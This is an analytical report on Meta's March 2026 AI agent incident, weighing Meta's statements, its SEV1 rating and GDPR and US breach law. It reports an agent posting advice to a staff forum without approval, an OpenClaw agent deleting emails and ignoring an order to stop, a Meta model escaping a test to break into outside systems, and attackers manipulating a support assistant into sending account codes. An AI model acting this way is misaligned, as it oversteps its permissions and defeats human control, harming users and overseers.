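# Meta's public account of its March 2026 AI agent data-exposure incident

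## What happened at Meta in March 2026, and what the company said

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect technical advice on a discussion forum for staff. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours other employees could open company and user data they were not authorised to see. The news site The Information first reported the incident on 18 March, based on internal Meta documents. Meta confirmed the incident but never published a report on it.

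Meta's public account consists of brief remarks by spokespeople to The Information, The Verge and The Guardian. They said that no one had mishandled user data, that a human could have given the same bad advice, and that the engineer who followed it could have prevented the incident by checking. The press also learned that Meta had internally rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its severity scale.

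### AI agents, OpenClaw and Meta's in-house tool

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. An ordinary chatbot only shows that text to its user. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take steps by itself, such as posting a message or changing a file. Most agents work in a loop. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as functions for searching a folder or writing to a message board. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs it and sends back the result, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

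An agent can post on a staff forum if its developers have given it a tool that writes to the forum. To prevent it from posting without permission, developers can make the software halt before every post until a person clicks a button. Alternatively, someone can instruct the model to ask first, but models do not always follow their instructions. Meta has not said which of these safeguards its tool had, if either.

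OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025 under a different name, and it became popular in early 2026. Users instruct it through messaging apps and can give it access to their email and files. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox, recommend what to delete, and confirm with her before acting. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent began deleting messages without confirming and continued after she told it to stop. According to the technology outlet VentureBeat, Yue blamed context compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a session that has grown too long for the model to process at once. By her account,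 which VentureBeat could not independently verify, the instruction to ask first was lost in the process.

Yue's inbox had nothing to do with the March incident, but many articles told the two stories together and some readers confused them. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists "Meta's OpenClaw" as the system at fault. But Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that the agent was "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment", which makes it an in-house tool of the same general kind. That environment did not stop the agent from posting to a forum that other staff could read.

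Agents were already part of daily work at Meta. The Next Web (2026) described two tools: MyClaw, which gives employees access to internal files and chat logs and lets them communicate with colleagues or colleagues' agents, and Second Brain, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. Small (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an ‘AI Chief of Staff’*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that employees' personal agents message each other on an internal board. An agent posting to a staff forum would not have looked strange there. However, no reporter has linked MyClaw or Second Brain to the incident, so it would be a guess to say that either was involved.

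### The chain of events

The fullest account is the original article by Jyoti Mann in The Information, *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. Mann had seen internal Meta communications and an incident report. Most later coverage retells that article, so when several outlets agree on a detail, they usually all took it from Mann.

The incident began when an employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum. A software engineer had the in-house agent analyse the question, and the agent then posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval. The Verge reported that the agent should have shown the answer only to the engineer, and that it was unclear whether the engineer had planned to post it publicly.

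The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. TechCrunch's article, excerpted in Briefly's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents*, identifies this person as the employee who had asked the question, as do Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* and Privacy Guides. The Verge mentioned only "an employee", and Clayton only "the engineer that acted on that". So the incident probably involved two people, one who ran the agent and one who asked the question and acted on the reply, though Meta has not confirmed this.

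Nobody outside Meta knows what the second of them did. Engadget writes of a "domino effect" and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* of a "chain reaction", but neither describes the steps involved. As a result, people without authorisation could open systems that held company and user data, whether or not anyone did. The exposure lasted almost two hours, according to The Verge and most other accounts. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives "over two hours" and credits the figure to The Information, which looks like a mistake. The exposure had ended by the time The Verge published its report.

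The wrong advice may not have been the only cause. Engadget reports that Meta's internal report mentioned additional issues that led to the breach. Privacy Guides, citing an employee who spoke to The Information, says other security issues contributed to the *severity* of the incident. If these issues helped cause the breach, the same advice might have done no harm on a system without them. If they only made the breach worse, the advice would have led to an exposure anyway, though perhaps a smaller or shorter one. Neither outlet says what the issues were.

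Mann wrote on Wednesday 18 March that the incident had happened "last week", which puts it at about 9 to 15 March. Several later sources date it to 18 March, including the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, the OECD entry and VentureBeat, which refers to "the March 18 Meta exposure". *Incident 1471* relies only on The Verge's article, which also dates the incident to "last week". These later sources most likely mistook the date of the first news report for the date of the incident.

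### What Meta told each newspaper

Meta's first and shortest comment came on 18 March, when a spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information and said that "no user data was mishandled" as a result. Meta did not explain what it meant by "mishandled".

The Verge had published its article by 19 March, when Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quoted it at length. The article contains most of what Meta has said about the incident. Clayton repeated the sentence about user data and added, "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question." The Verge paraphrased Clayton as saying that the agent had done nothing technical beyond posting inaccurate advice, which a human could also have done. The Verge objected in the same article that a human might have tested the advice further before sharing it.

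Clayton also said that "the employee interacting with the system was fully aware" of communicating with "an automated bot", citing "a disclaimer noted in the footer" and "the employee's own reply on that thread". It is not obvious which employee Clayton meant. "Interacting with the system" would fit the engineer who ran the agent, who must have known it was an agent. But the footer and the reply fit the person who read the advice on the forum, and the remark helps Meta's defense only if it refers to that person.

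Clayton also told The Verge, "Had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks ..." In *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, Landymore read this as an attempt to shift the blame to human error, but thought it unclear whether Meta had more to gain by playing the incident down out of embarrassment or playing it up as a sign of what AI can do.

The Guardian followed with a report on 20 March. ITPro reports that Meta told the Guardian, too, that "no user data was mishandled". The Guardian's article doesn't mention the missing approval, so someone who read only that article would have no reason to think the agent had done anything it wasn't asked to do.

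Meta's quoted remarks do not mention the missing approval either. Mann described the post as the unapproved action that set off the incident, while Clayton described it as only a response and said the agent otherwise "took no action". The two descriptions are factually compatible, but Clayton's wording makes the agent sound like a chatbot answering its user, whereas in Mann's account it answered someone who had never addressed it.

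### Who vouches for each claim

Outlets that worked from the same article sometimes credit the same statement to different people. The most important case is the claim that there was no evidence that anyone took advantage of the exposure or made data public. Engadget attributes it to "a source", while The Decoder attributes it to a Meta spokesperson, in the same sentence as the remark about user data. If The Decoder is right, Meta has publicly stated what its investigation found; otherwise, the claim comes from an unnamed person and Meta has committed itself only to the word "mishandled". The opening of Mann's article quotes the spokesperson only on user data, which slightly favours Engadget's version. Until Meta repeats the claim under its own name, it is safer to treat it as coming from an unnamed source.

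The table sorts the main claims by who stands behind them.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The incident took place | Meta on the record, to The Information |
| An engineer had the agent analyse another employee's question | Internal documents seen by The Information |
| The agent posted its reply without the engineer's approval | Internal documents seen by The Information; Meta's quoted remarks do not address it |
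| The agent should have shown the reply only to the engineer | The Verge, without a stated source |
| The advice was inaccurate | Meta on the record, to The Verge |
| An engineer acted on the advice | Meta on the record, to The Verge |
| The person who acted was the person who had asked | TechCrunch, Engadget and Privacy Guides, retelling The Information |
| Company and user data lay open for almost two hours | The Information, apparently from the internal report |
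| Meta graded the incident SEV1 | The Information, apparently from the internal report; The Verge gives the same grade |
| Additional issues played a part | The internal report, according to Engadget; an employee, according to Privacy Guides |
| "No user data was mishandled" | Meta on the record, to all three newspapers |
| No evidence that anyone exploited the exposure | An unnamed source, according to Engadget; a Meta spokesperson, according to The Decoder |
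| The agent did nothing except post a reply | Meta on the record, to The Verge |
| The reply carried a disclaimer, and the employee knew it came from a bot | Meta on the record, to The Verge |
| Better knowledge or other checks would have prevented the incident | Meta on the record, to The Verge; a judgement about what would have happened |
| The amount of data was "massive" | TechCrunch's wording; no figure behind it |
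| The agent held valid credentials and privileged access | VentureBeat's inference |

### Claims that the first reports do not support

Some later coverage went well beyond Mann's article and Clayton's remarks. SentiSense's *Meta Experiences Large Sensitive Data Leak Due to AI Agent Error*, a machine-written summary, says the agent bypassed identity and access management, the systems that control who can open what, and exposed source code and business strategies. The early reporting supports neither claim. The claim about access controls is the most consequential addition, and it contradicts Clayton's account, in which the agent only wrote a reply and a person took the remaining steps.

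VentureBeat made a subtler version of the claim, writing that the agent had held valid credentials, passed every identity check and operated with privileged access. It linked the incident to a pattern that security researchers call the confused deputy, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. In this pattern, someone tricks a trusted program into misusing its own authority. VentureBeat introduced this as what "the available evidence suggests" and conceded that the exposure "hasn't been publicly explained at a forensic level yet". ComplexDiscovery then repeated the point about credentials as fact.

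The pattern fits this incident badly. Although the agent presumably had valid credentials to post on the internal forum, the exposure happened when an engineer followed its advice, probably using the engineer's own permissions. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". His reading is closer to what Meta and Mann reported.

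Other accounts change what happened on the forum. Harvey (2026), in *This Week in AI*, wrote that the agent had posted an unauthorised analysis of company and user data, which suggests that the data appeared in the thread. In the original account, the agent analysed a technical question, and the data became accessible only after someone acted on the answer. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, describes an engineer who asked an agent a routine question and followed its steps. That version leaves out the colleague, the forum and the missing approval, so it doesn't show that the agent did something nobody had asked it to do.

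Knowles also attributes to Meta the statement that the data did not leak outside the company. The statement is not among Meta's remarks to the three newspapers, and it may be a loose rendering of the claim that nobody had made data public. It may well be true, though, because every account describes exposure to employees. *AI incident at Meta drives improvements in the security and control*, published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, credits Meta's security teams with detecting and containing the exposure. It also reports that the company restricted access at once, reviewed the systems involved and has since strengthened its controls on AI agents. Meta announced none of these steps in its remarks to the newspapers, and INCIBE's references are a Guardian article and a page on an AI news site. Its text is therefore poor evidence that Meta changed anything, although a large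 company would be expected to take such steps after a serious incident.

### What Meta has not disclosed

Meta has never published the advice, so nobody outside the company can judge how bad the mistake was. A competent engineer might have spotted it at a glance, or the advice might have been plausible and failed only because of some peculiarity of Meta's systems. The company also hasn't said which systems the engineer changed or what the change was.

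It is equally unclear what data was exposed. "Company and user data" could mean anything from technical logs with account numbers in them to private messages. ITPro describes "huge amounts" of data and TechCrunch "massive amounts", but neither gives a figure. Meta has not said how many users the data concerned or how many employees could have opened it. The accounts refer to engineers or employees, and Small puts Meta's workforce at 78,000, so anywhere from a single team to tens of thousands of people could have had access.

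It is also unknown whether anyone opened the data. Particle News, an automated digest, cites insiders who said Meta's systems had logged access during the exposure, but it does not identify the report it drew on. If the insiders are right, Meta should be able to tell who opened what, but it has released no such finding.

Meta has disclosed nothing about the agent except that it resembles OpenClaw. It has not named the tool or the underlying language model, which could be Meta's own or, as with Second Brain, another company's. It has not explained why the agent posted without approval. The engineer's instruction may have been ambiguous, the model may have failed to follow a rule, or the software may have lacked an approval step, and each would require a different fix. Meta has also not specified the "additional issues" in the internal report.

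Meta does not appear to have added to its account since The Guardian's article. ITPro asked the company for comment and printed no reply. The closest thing to a later disclosure came through Reuters in August 2026. According to The Next Web's summary, *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, an internal post from April described unchecked AI agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions" that a person would probably not take. Major technical and security incidents, including possible data leaks, had risen 40% from the year before, and the time staff spent dealing with them had risen 70%. These figures cover the whole company and do not single out the March incident. Meta declined to comment on them.

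Meta was more open about another incident that August than about the March one, which became public through a leak. On 5 August it disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into an outside organisation's systems. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about it two days later. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, counted Meta as the third large developer to admit that its agents had got out of control.

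## What the SEV1 rating says about the incident

The SEV1 rating is weak evidence that the March incident caused serious harm or that Meta takes data protection seriously. The Information called the incident "a major security alert", while Meta, according to The Guardian, said the alert showed how seriously it takes data protection.

### How Meta opens and reviews a SEV

SEV stands for "Site Event", according to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Meta engineers about predicting which code changes will cause trouble. Staff report a SEV when a product's core function fails and there is no workaround, when many customers report the same critical issue, or when an important problem arises with privacy, security, pricing or billing. Exposing data to the wrong employees therefore qualifies, even if Facebook and Instagram keep running and no user notices.

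Some SEVs begin when Meta's monitoring systems, which continuously check its infrastructure, detect a fault and notify a person, according to @Scale (2023), Meta's series of engineering conferences. Responders then gather experts from across the company to find the cause and limit the effects. Employees also open SEVs themselves, and Meta encourages them to do so from their first day. *Meta's SEV Culture*, the abstract of an @Scale talk, suggests that having more SEVs makes the company more reliable. *Blameless Incidents*, the abstract of a USENIX talk about Facebook's approach, says the SEV programme covers everything from a failure of the whole site to a small fault in a minor service.

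*How Meta runs blameless Post-mortems at scale* (hamy.xyz, 2024) is the most detailed recent description of Meta's SEV process. It was written by a former Instagram engineer who handled more than 50 SEVs in three and a half years. According to the engineer, staff create an entry in a custom program, which collects status updates, discussion and a timeline. Once they have dealt with the problem, they add a report on its cause and impact. The incident report that The Information saw was probably a document of this kind.

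The SEVs with the greatest impact then go to regular review meetings, usually a company-wide one for the worst and smaller ones for particular areas, including privacy. Each SEV has an owner, typically from the area that caused the problem or suffered most from it. The owner goes through the timeline with incident response specialists and people who run related systems. The group asks why each step took as long as it did, and the owner assigns follow-up work before closing the SEV. Meta has not said whether the March incident went through such a meeting.

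### SEV1 is not Meta's top grade

SEV1 is the second-highest level on Meta's scale, according to The Verge's report, which Slashdot quotes, and to Privacy Guides, ITPro and The Decoder. Some articles about the incident call it the highest. The level above it would be SEV0 by the usual numbering, but Meta has not published its current scale.

The mistake is easy to make, because SEV1 used to be the top grade. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), which analysed thousands of network incidents at Facebook between 2011 and 2018, describes a scale of three levels:

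- SEV3, the lowest, covered contained failures, broken internal tools and faults that customers barely noticed.
- SEV2 covered the loss of a particular Facebook feature, or the failure of a critical internal tool that put the site at risk.
- SEV1 covered the failure of an entire product or data centre, or an outage across several products.

Meta must have added a higher grade later. Many other companies still put SEV1 at the top, as Splunk's *Incident Severity Levels 1-5 Explained* notes, so a reader who knows the term from another workplace would naturally assume Meta does too.

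### Earlier events at the same level

One earlier SEV1 became public in 2022, when The Verge obtained an internal report about a fault in Facebook's News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that users see. Facebook designated the fault a level-one SEV, according to the part of the article copied in the AI Incident Database. The software was supposed to suppress posts from accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation, but it showed them more widely, raising views by as much as 30% worldwide. It also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Engineers could not find the cause at first, and the surge subsided and returned several times before they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

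TechHQ gives Russia's block of Facebook and Instagram as another example of a level-one event. A government imposed that block, so the rating evidently does not imply that anyone at Meta made a mistake.

These events differ from the March incident in almost every respect. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) reports that the ranking fault lasted six months and changed what users around the world saw. The March exposure lasted about two hours and, as far as anyone has reported, opened data only to employees. It is also unclear whether level one was still the top grade on Meta's scale in 2022, so the ranking fault may have been rated higher than the March incident.

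But Meta's public comments on the two incidents were similar. In 2022 its spokesperson Joe Osborne said the ranking fault "had no meaningful, long-term impact on the problematic content people saw". Carpenter complained that Osborne gave no data to support this. In March 2026 Meta again played down the effects of an incident to which it had given a high severity rating internally, and again released nothing that would let outsiders check.

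### Whether SEV1 proves serious harm

The rating is arguably evidence of harm. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, defines a severity level as a measure of how seriously an event affects a business. Facebook's old examples of SEV1 were all failures that had actually happened. The rating was also uncommon. In 2017, only 4% of the SEVs involving Facebook's core network devices, and 5% of those involving the switches that connect racks of servers, reached SEV1.

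But those examples and percentages concern network failures, where the damage is visible at once because a service stops working. In a data exposure, responders may quickly learn which systems are open and roughly how many people can reach them, but to find out who opened anything they have to search access logs, if the logs exist. A grade that staff assign in the first hour therefore has to rest largely on what could happen. Facebook's old scale already allowed for this at SEV2, where a broken internal tool qualified if it endangered the site.

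The grade also reflected an incident's worst point. According to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures*, engineers did not lower it as they brought the problem under control. If Meta still follows that rule, the March incident would have stayed a SEV1 after the exposure ended, and perhaps even after an investigation found that nobody had looked at the data.

The SEV1 rating suggests that the incident was not trivial. Meta opens SEVs even for small problems, so the existence of one is little evidence of a serious incident, but small problems do not normally get the second-highest grade. Whoever chose the rating presumably knew which data were exposed, information that outsiders still lack. The rating is therefore fairly good evidence that Meta's staff considered the exposure dangerous, though it is poor evidence that any user was harmed.

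### What a review would ask about March

In *Fail at Scale* (2015), Maurer described how Facebook reviewed incidents, covering detection, escalation, remediation and prevention. Maurer, who was technical lead of the team responsible for the reliability of Facebook's user-facing products, wrote that reviews were meant to help people understand the incident and make a repeat less likely or less damaging, not to assign blame. In 2024, hamy.xyz listed similar steps but separated mitigation, which stops the immediate damage, from remediation, which fixes the problem for everyone affected.

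The table applies Maurer's four headings to the March incident.

| Heading | Questions for the review | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did an alarm, a dashboard or a user reveal the problem? | Nothing from Meta; INCIBE credits the company's security teams, but its source is unclear |
| Escalation | Did the right people get involved quickly? Could an alarm have brought them in? | Meta rated the incident SEV1; the times and teams are unknown |
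| Remediation | What fixed the problem? Could software do it automatically next time? | The exposure ended after almost two hours; the steps are unknown |
| Prevention | What would stop this type of failure from recurring, or reduce its impact? | Clayton said that other checks would have avoided it; Meta has announced no changes |

Only the question about remediation has even a partial answer, and the two-hour figure is less informative than it looks. It includes the time Meta took to notice the exposure, reach the right team and close the access. If an alarm went off after five minutes and engineers then took nearly two hours to close the access, Meta needs a faster way to undo such changes. But if nobody noticed for nearly two hours, until an employee happened to find the data, and an engineer then closed the access in five minutes, the repair went well and the monitoring failed. hamy.xyz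 gives an invented example of the same problem, an incident that lasts two and a half days mainly because staff spend two of them looking for the responsible team.

Meta could publish these details without naming any employee, and it has done something similar before. Gergely recalls in the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter that Meta released a post-mortem and an apology after an outage took down all its services for about seven hours in 2021. In May 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by getting Meta's AI support assistant to send verification codes to email addresses they controlled. Meta also investigated that incident under the SEV process, but it had published no post-mortem by mid-June.

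### Whether the alert shows that Meta takes data protection seriously

Meta's remark to The Guardian has some merit. Meta's staff gave the incident a high severity rating and wrote a report, which suggests that the company had a working procedure for such incidents and that someone used it. A company that cared little about internal access might have fixed the problem quietly, given the incident a low rating or never recorded it.

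However, an alert can only show how a company responds after something has gone wrong. In @Scale's *Advertising at Meta*, Meta's engineers list three ways to reduce losses from SEVs: have fewer and smaller failures, detect them sooner, and mitigate them faster. A SEV1 alert is part of detection and mitigation. It provides no evidence that Meta has fewer or smaller failures, and Meta needed one because prevention had already failed. The quality of the response is also uncertain as long as nobody outside Meta knows what happened during the two hours.

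Later events give little reason to think that prevention improved. In June 2026 Meta suspended a programme that recorded employees' computer use to train AI models, after a security lapse exposed keystrokes, conversations and performance data to all staff. The source, OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak* (2026), is another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor and does not connect the lapse to the March incident. But both incidents exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it. The 40% rise in major incidents that Reuters reported in August also suggests that prevention did not improve. Some of that rise could reflect more diligent reporting, because Meta urges its staff to open SEVs, but probably not much of it, since major incidents are hard to overlook and the time staff spent on them rose by even more.

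### The "additional issues" in the internal report

The additional issues that Engadget and Privacy Guides reported, whatever they were, count against any explanation that blames a single cause, whether a rogue agent or a careless engineer.

*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures*, which draws on Facebook's own incident data, defines a root cause as something without which the failure would not have appeared, and it counts a SEV with several root causes under each of them. By that definition, the agent's advice and a flaw elsewhere in Meta's systems could both be root causes of the March exposure. Clayton may be right that other checks by the engineer would have prevented the incident, but repairing such a flaw could also have prevented it.

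The possible flaw depends on what the engineer did. If the engineer changed code, the change should have gone through several safeguards. Abreu and colleagues write that all code at Meta undergoes peer review, automated tests and a small trial release before deployment. Meta also uses a statistical model to hold back risky changes at certain times, such as holidays. In tests on past data, blocking the riskiest 10% of changes would have stopped only about 28% of SEVs. A dangerous code change in March would have had to pass or bypass these safeguards, which would be a second failure. If the engineer instead altered a permission or ran a command by hand, the safeguards for code may not have applied. The question would then be why one employee could open sensitive data to others without a second person's approval.

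Facebook had long known that changes made by its staff could cause incidents. Maurer reported in 2015 that the company had substantially fewer incidents at weekends, although traffic stayed the same, and that one of only two incident-free weeks in a six-month period was the week of Christmas. The infrastructure could largely repair itself after machine failures, which left changes by staff as a major source of trouble. Maurer did not blame carelessness. Facebook therefore built tools that checked new settings for errors, tried them on a few servers first and made them easy to reverse.

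If one of the additional issues was a missing safeguard of this sort, correcting the agent would not be enough, because another engineer could expose the data again by making the same change on a colleague's advice.

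## What "no user data was mishandled" does and does not claim

The SEV1 rating shows that Meta's staff considered the exposure dangerous. The company has said publicly only that "no user data was mishandled" afterward. It most likely meant that nobody had misused the data. The statement leaves open whether anyone looked at the data, and under European law the exposure could count as a breach even if nobody did.

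### Exposure, access, misuse and departure

Four different things can happen to data in an incident like this one:

- Exposure: people without authorisation could open the data, whether or not anyone did.
- Access: someone without authorisation opened or queried it.
- Misuse: someone who had opened it copied, shared or exploited it.
- Departure: the data left the company, for example in a message to a journalist or on a personal phone.

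Meta cannot have meant to deny the exposure, because it confirmed the incident, which consisted of that exposure. Leaving user data open to the wrong employees is arguably mishandling in ordinary English, so Meta must have used "mishandled" in a narrower sense. The Decoder paraphrased it as "misused", which is probably how most readers understood it. Sending the data outside the company would also be mishandling by almost any definition.

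It is unclear whether the statement means that nobody opened the data. If Meta knew that nobody had, it could have said so just as briefly, and that would have been far more reassuring. Its choice of the vaguer word "mishandled" is evidence that it could not rule access out, but only weak evidence, because companies often settle on a phrase before an investigation ends and then keep repeating it.

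The denial is also limited to user data and does not cover the company data in the exposed systems. It would still be true if an employee had copied a confidential business plan during those two hours.

| What may have happened | Did Meta deny it? | What would support a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | No | Permission records showing that nobody new could open the data |
| Access | Unclear | Complete logs showing no reads by unauthorised accounts |
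| Misuse | Probably, for user data | Proof that there was no access, or a check of what each person did with the data |
| Departure | Almost certainly, for user data | Proof that there was no access, or records of transfers from company devices and networks |

### The evidence Meta would need

Large companies keep much of their data in warehouses, systems of tables that employees search by writing queries. A warehouse can record which account ran each query, when, and on which table. To find out whether anyone improperly opened the March data, investigators would first list every system that the engineer's change had opened. They would then collect every read of those systems during the two hours and remove those by accounts that already had permission. Any remaining reads would be unauthorised access. If there were none, Meta could also rule out that the data was misused or left the company,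 since someone would have had to open it first.

Checking the logs only works if they cover every route to the data. Employees may be able to reach the same records through a query tool, a dashboard or a program of their own, and a log of one route does not show the others. A scheduled job might have copied an open table to another location, where people could still read it after Meta had closed the original. An employee's AI agent with access to internal files could also have read exposed data while looking for something else, without the employee noticing. There are no reports that any of this happened in March, but a thorough review would have to check.

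If the logs did show unauthorised reads, reviewers would have to judge each one, because an engineer fixing a fault and an engineer looking up an acquaintance can run the same query. They would need to ask the people concerned, and check whether those people had downloaded the results, pasted them into a message or saved them elsewhere. Even then, they could miss a photograph of a screen, which leaves no trace in a log. It also matters who reviews the reads, because the team that runs the affected system would prefer to find nothing.

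Meta published none of this evidence. It did not say how many unauthorised reads it found, which logs it had checked or who had checked them. It may still have had good grounds for its statement. The first comment came between three and nine days after the incident, which is enough time to search the logs for a two-hour period if the logs are good. But "no user data was mishandled" is a stronger claim than the unnamed source's remark that there was *no evidence* of exploitation. That remark would be true even if the logs were patchy. Engadget commented that the outcome may have owed more to "dumb luck" than anything else, and if so, it would be weak evidence of how well Meta protects its data.

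### When an exposure is a breach under EU law

Article 4(12) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it. The regulation does not use the word "mishandled", and its definition of a breach doesn't require harm or an outside attacker.

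Article 33 requires the company to notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The company must document every breach, including those it does not report, with the facts, the effects and the steps it took. Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

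The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives the example in its *Guidelines 9/2022* of someone accidentally sending personal data to the wrong department of a company. If the company has reason to trust the recipients to leave the data alone or delete it, the risk may be low enough that it need not notify the regulator, but a breach has still occurred.

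In that example the data reaches someone. The March incident raises the harder question of whether it is enough that employees *could* have opened the data. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta on behalf of the whole EU, decided in an earlier case against the company that this possibility was enough.

### The passwords Facebook stored in readable form

Facebook normally stores passwords in a scrambled form that nobody can read. In January 2019 it discovered that it had also been saving some of them as plain text in internal logs. According to the case summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024), Facebook used filtering software to remove passwords and other sensitive details from data before logging it. For Facebook Lite, a lightweight version of the app, the filter ran only after the data reached a second server. The Lite server was not supposed to log anything directly,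 but it did, so the passwords never passed through the filter. Meta attributed the problem to code changes in November and December 2018.

A security review found the first batch of passwords on 7 January 2019, and staff found a much larger one on 31 January. Tens of millions of EU users were affected. Silicon Republic's *Meta fined €91m by DPC for improperly storing passwords* (2024) puts the total at 200 million to 600 million passwords, in a system that employees could access.

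The security journalist Brian Krebs made this public on 21 March 2019, and Facebook confirmed it the same day. The company acknowledged storing some passwords "in a readable format" but said its investigation had found no internal misuse or unauthorised access, according to teiss' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta €91 million for improper password storage*. Krebs, citing an unnamed senior employee, reported that access logs showed about 2,000 engineers or developers had made some nine million queries for data containing readable passwords.

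Both accounts can be true. An engineer who searches a log for the cause of a crash may get back thousands of lines containing passwords and never look at a password. So Facebook could say it had found no abuse even though its staff had retrieved the data on a huge scale. For the same reason, "no user data was mishandled" is poor evidence that nobody opened the data in March 2026.

Facebook informed the Irish regulator on the day the story broke, seven weeks after the second discovery. It took the view that no personal data breach had occurred. The regulator opened an inquiry in April 2019 and reached its decision on 26 September 2024. It found that passwords readable by employees were an unauthorised disclosure or access, and that Facebook had also lost control of them, because for a time it did not know it was storing them. It issued a reprimand and three fines totalling €91 million:

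- €75 million for inadequate security, mainly the missing filter on the Facebook Lite server (Articles 5(1)(f) and 32(1)).
- €8 million for failing to notify the regulator in time about the discovery of 31 January (Article 33(1)).
- €8 million for failing to document either discovery as a breach (Article 33(5)).

Meta had argued that its investigation found no evidence of abuse by anyone inside or outside the company. The Data Protection Commission replied that Meta could not reasonably have discounted the risks within the notification period. Under the law, the duty to notify depends on what a company can know in the first few days, so a reassuring result weeks later does not excuse its silence. The duty to document a breach similarly prevents a company from inventing a justification afterwards, because the record dates from the time of discovery.

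After the fine, Meta said it had "proactively flagged this issue" to the regulator, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook owner Meta fined €91m by Irish Data Protection Commission* (2024). This is true but incomplete. *DPC Adopts Broad Interpretation of Definition of "Personal Data Breach"*, an analysis by the Irish law firm Matheson, notes that Facebook expressly said in its email of 21 March that the email was not a breach notification.

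The High Court may overturn the regulator's interpretation. The Irish Times' *Meta asks High Court to overturn wholly disproportionate €91 million fine* (2025) reports that Meta asked the court to quash the decision, arguing in part that the regulator had "misinterpreted and misapplied" the definition of a breach. No ruling seems to have been reported. If Meta wins on this point, an exposure that nobody used might no longer count as a breach.

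As things stand, the March exposure was probably a personal data breach if it included data about people in the EU, but Meta has not said whether it did. Even if it was a breach, Meta may not have had to report it. Matheson concludes that a company may have to report an internal exposure even if the employees are trusted and have signed confidentiality agreements. But anyone who reads a password may be able to take over the account, whereas the sensitivity of the March data is unknown, and the March exposure was much shorter. If Meta checked complete logs within 72 hours and found no unauthorised reads, it could reasonably have decided that the risk was too low to require a report. It would still have had to document the incident, and the internal report that The Information saw may have been part of that record. Nothing public shows that Meta broke the GDPR in March.

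### US breach laws and the 2020 FTC order

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 33. Each state has its own breach law, and many resemble California's, which defines a breach as the unauthorised *acquisition* of computerised data. An exposure that nobody exploited normally falls outside that definition. Some states, including New York, also count unauthorised access as a breach.

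Many of these laws make an exception for employees who act in good faith. In California, it is not a breach if an employee acquires personal information for the company's purposes and there is no further use or unauthorised disclosure. Maine and Nebraska have similar exceptions. These exceptions would probably protect Meta if an engineer had run a routine query in March and received a few rows that should have been off limits. They would not cover an engineer who went looking for a former partner's messages, because that search would not be for Meta's purposes. The state laws also leave out much of the information Meta has about its users, because they cover only certain kinds, typically a name combined with something like a Social Security number or bank details, or a login with its password.

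Meta's statement is therefore more useful as a defence in the United States than in Europe. If nobody took user data for their own ends or passed it on, most states probably would not have required Meta to give notice. Under the Irish regulator's reading of the GDPR, the same fact would help show that the risk was low, but not that no breach occurred.

Meta is also under a 20-year order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The order took effect in 2020, following a 2019 settlement in which Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated an earlier privacy order. Among other things, Meta must have controls that let only employees with a business need open tables known to contain users' information, and it must scan its systems for passwords in plain text. An independent assessor examines Meta's privacy programme, and Mark Zuckerberg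 has to certify compliance.

Those access controls are meant to prevent what happened in March. A two-hour failure does not by itself show that Meta lacked them, because even well-designed controls can fail. An assessor would want to know how one engineer was able to undo them and how soon Meta noticed. The order also requires Meta to report incidents to the FTC within 30 days if they affect at least 500 users and involve outside parties, such as app developers, obtaining or using data in violation of Meta's platform terms. An exposure to Meta's own employees does not appear to qualify.

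Meta is not publicly known to have notified any regulator about the March incident. Neither Meta's quoted remarks nor The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) mentions a notification. This is weak evidence that Meta notified nobody, because companies report breaches to data protection regulators privately and the regulators do not normally publish the reports.

### The staff-tracking data of June 2026

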